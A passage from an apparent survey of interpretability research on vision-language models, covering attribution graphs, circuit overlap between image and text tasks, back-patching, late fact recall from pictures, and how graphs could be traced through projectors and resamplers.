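Damianos and colleagues give no average over a test set, so the examples don't show how often transcoders do better. If the patch scores are simple sums of the latents' contributions, each score equals the reconstructed MLP output, minus its constant term, multiplied by g. Transcoders and SAEs reconstruct the same output here, with nearly the same FVU (0.049 and 0.048). Any difference between their patch scores must then come from the constant terms and the reconstruction errors. The experiment therefore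 can't show that transcoder latents are better units of computation, although only transcoders provide the direct links for a graph.

As a control, Damianos and colleagues asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" alongside an irrelevant photograph. Removing the highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answer's probability, and the graphs had few links from the image to the answer. This shows that removing ten patches doesn't always disrupt the model. But the answer doesn't depend on the image, so any choice of patches should pass this test. Removing random patches in the caption task would be a stricter control.

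They also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. GPT-5 labelled 150 of the model's answers, 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each graph, Damianos and colleagues calculated five properties:

- the average number of nodes on a path
- the number of layers a path spans
- the distance between tokens along a path
- how evenly activation is spread over the latents
- the share of activation in the strongest latent

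The differences were small. For example, the average token distance was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. A classifier using all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it scored the hallucinated answer higher in 68% of pairs containing one answer of each kind. A random classifier scored 0.55 in their test, though it would average 0.5. With 150 examples, the standard error is about 0.04, so there is probably some signal. However, token distance also depends on the length of the question and answer, and they did not compare the classifier with one based on length alone. The result doesn't identify a mechanism that causes hallucinations.

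The latents were hard to label. Only 4 of the 40,960 fired for a single text token, while about half fired for between 21 and 100 different tokens. A latent that fires for several words can still be meaningful, since a good "dog" latent should also respond to "puppy", but one example is rarely enough to label it reliably.

### The same task with different components

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) instead compared the components a model uses for image and text versions of the same task, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks. The models were usually more accurate with text. For example, Gemma scored 89.3% when counting words and 73.4% when counting objects.

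For each version, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron. They then kept the smallest set of the most important ones that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. They measured the overlap between the image and text sets on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.18 overall, but differed by position:

| Position | Overlap between image and text | Effect of swapping the components |
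|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | about 0 | performance falls to chance level |
| The question | 0.12 | little effect |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 0.38 | little effect |

Different components can do much the same job at the question and at the last token, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a model solves a task in two different ways. The swaps are important because they show that the functional difference is mainly in how the model processes the image.

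Nikankin and colleagues suspected that visual tokens become similar to text too late for the model to make full use of them when processing the question. To test this, they ran the model, saved the visual tokens' states from later layers, and inserted them into earlier layers in a second run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had introduced this method, called back-patching, for text questions that require two steps of reasoning. With images, it raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. Accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

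These gains come from the best of many layer combinations, so they probably overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing. To check whether this explained the gains, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions too, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. The exception was recalling facts, where back-patching hardly helped Qwen and Gemma, and the text versions gained more in over half the settings.

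### Recognising something but not recalling the fact

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared how well 14 models recalled facts about a subject when given its name or its picture. They asked questions such as which country a glacier is in, and kept only pictures that the model had identified correctly. For models built from an existing language model, the original language model answered the text version. Accuracy was lower with pictures for 11 of the 14 models. The table gives accuracy for six of them, including on a second test in which they had to reason in a few sentences before answering.

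| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The text comparison for LLaVA-1.5 used Llama 2 Chat, but the standard LLaVA-1.5 builds on Vicuna, so part of its loss may reflect different text training. LLaVA-MORE lost more, although its comparison used the Llama 3.1 model it builds on.

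To find the layers involved, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which layers' outputs mattered most. With text, the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the last token were important. With pictures, the three LLaVA models tested used only the middle to late layers, whereas Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups. The researchers conclude that the LLaVA models recognise the subject too late to use the early MLP layers, which retrieve facts about it.

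Inserting the MLP outputs that the text model produced at the name into the early layers of the LLaVA models fixed 35% of the errors on questions that only the text model had answered correctly. Inserting the same outputs at random positions fixed 16%, and back-patching fixed 13%. The missing early outputs therefore account for part of the loss. But nearly half of the improvement didn't depend on choosing a good position, and most errors remained.

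Further evidence came from linear classifiers trained to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at the question tokens. The classifiers did poorly in LLaVA's early layers and much better in its middle to late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. These results show when the object's identity reaches the question tokens, which can be later than when it first becomes readable at the visual tokens. Many of LLaVA's visual tokens already match related words at the model's input.

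The modality gap isn't enough to explain the delay. Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens also have much larger norms than its word embeddings, yet Qwen uses its early layers to recall facts. Venhoff and colleagues point to Qwen's extensive multimodal training to explain its early recall. They also report an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08 between LLaVA's visual tokens and word embeddings. That average includes unrelated words, so it would be low even if each visual token closely matched one word.

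Newer models still seem to answer more accurately when a question names its subject than when a photograph shows it. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% and 11% of questions correctly from photographs on two benchmarks, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. With 500 questions per benchmark, these small differences could be due to chance. The model also named the subject correctly in only 35% and 47% of cases, so recognition failures account for some of the difference.

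### Which obstacles come from the gap

The modality gap causes only some of the difficulties in tracing circuits from image tokens. Moving visual tokens closer to text would remove only those difficulties.

| Obstacle | Main cause | Would closing the gap help? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-trained transcoders may leave large errors at visual tokens | Different positions and lengths of the vectors | Yes, though training on images may also help |
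| Image and text versions of a concept activate different latents | An offset, or truly different directions | Only if the directions match too |
| The model doesn't use its early layers to recall facts | The subject's identity becomes usable too late | Not by itself |
| Starting nodes have no labels | Visual tokens don't come from a vocabulary | No |
| A visual token doesn't correspond to one region | Attention in the encoder, and in a resampler if there is one | No |
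| Many latents are near-duplicates | Probably redundant patches and a separate transcoder for each layer | Probably not |
| Labelling takes many GPU-hours and expert judgement | Few informative examples per image | No |
| The graph doesn't explain attention | Fixed attention weights, as in text graphs | No |

VISTA supports this distinction. It made visual tokens as easy as text for text-trained SAEs to reconstruct, but CLIP's latents still often fired outside the objects they corresponded to.

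### Extending the graph through the adapter

Starting the graph at the image itself would require transcoders for the vision encoder and a way through the adapter. A linear projector is the easiest adapter to include, because $p = Wv + b$ is already linear. The contribution of an encoder latent s to a language-model latent t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^\top J_{\text{enc}}\, W^\top J_{\text{LM}}\, e_t$$

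where $J_{\text{enc}}$ and $J_{\text{LM}}$ combine the fixed paths in the two networks. The constant b gets its own node. The projector needs no transcoder and adds no error node.

In an MLP projector, only GELU is nonlinear. For each coordinate, $\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Fixing Φ(u) at its recorded value makes the projector linear for that image:

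$$p = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\Phi(u)\big)\,u + b_2, \qquad u = W_1 v + b_1$$

The contributions then add up exactly, but they don't predict the effect of removing a feature. If u = 1 and a feature supplies 0.5 of it, its contribution is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0.50, because Φ(u) changes as well. The alternative is to train a transcoder for the projector. This would take relatively little compute because it needs only the projector's inputs and outputs, but the transcoder would add error nodes between the encoder and the language model.

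Tracing through a resampler takes more work. With the attention weights held fixed, each patch contributes to each query's output in proportion to its weight, so 64 queries and 576 patches give 36,864 links for every attention head. The resampler's own MLP layers need transcoders too. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph would still not explain why a query attended to the dog and not the sofa.

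Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, provide a method for this in language models. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The first layer of a resampler is simpler because query $q_i$ is the same for every image. Leaving out normalisation, biases and reconstruction error, its score for patch j is

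$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{s} a_{s,j}\; q_i^\top W_K\, d_s$$

so each of the patch's features makes a separate contribution. In later layers, the queries also depend on the image, and pairs of features are needed again. The method explains the scores before the softmax, but not directly how patches compete for attention.

Two studies have made progress on the encoder. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP image encoders. The transcoders typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with the largest errors in the middle layers. Classification accuracy was best preserved when the transcoders replaced MLP outputs in the later layers, or only those for the class token. LLaVA discards the class token, so the class-token result is of little help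 in tracing circuits from image tokens.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how CLIP and DINO encoders recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" from fire and an upset face. It labels latents automatically by correlating their activations with a language model's annotations of the icons. For each icon, it allows only labels for things the annotations list as present. This reduces the work of labelling but hides cases in which a latent fires for something absent. The paper's graphs average activations over all patches. A graph that continues into LLaVA would have to keep the patches separate because each patch becomes a different visual token.
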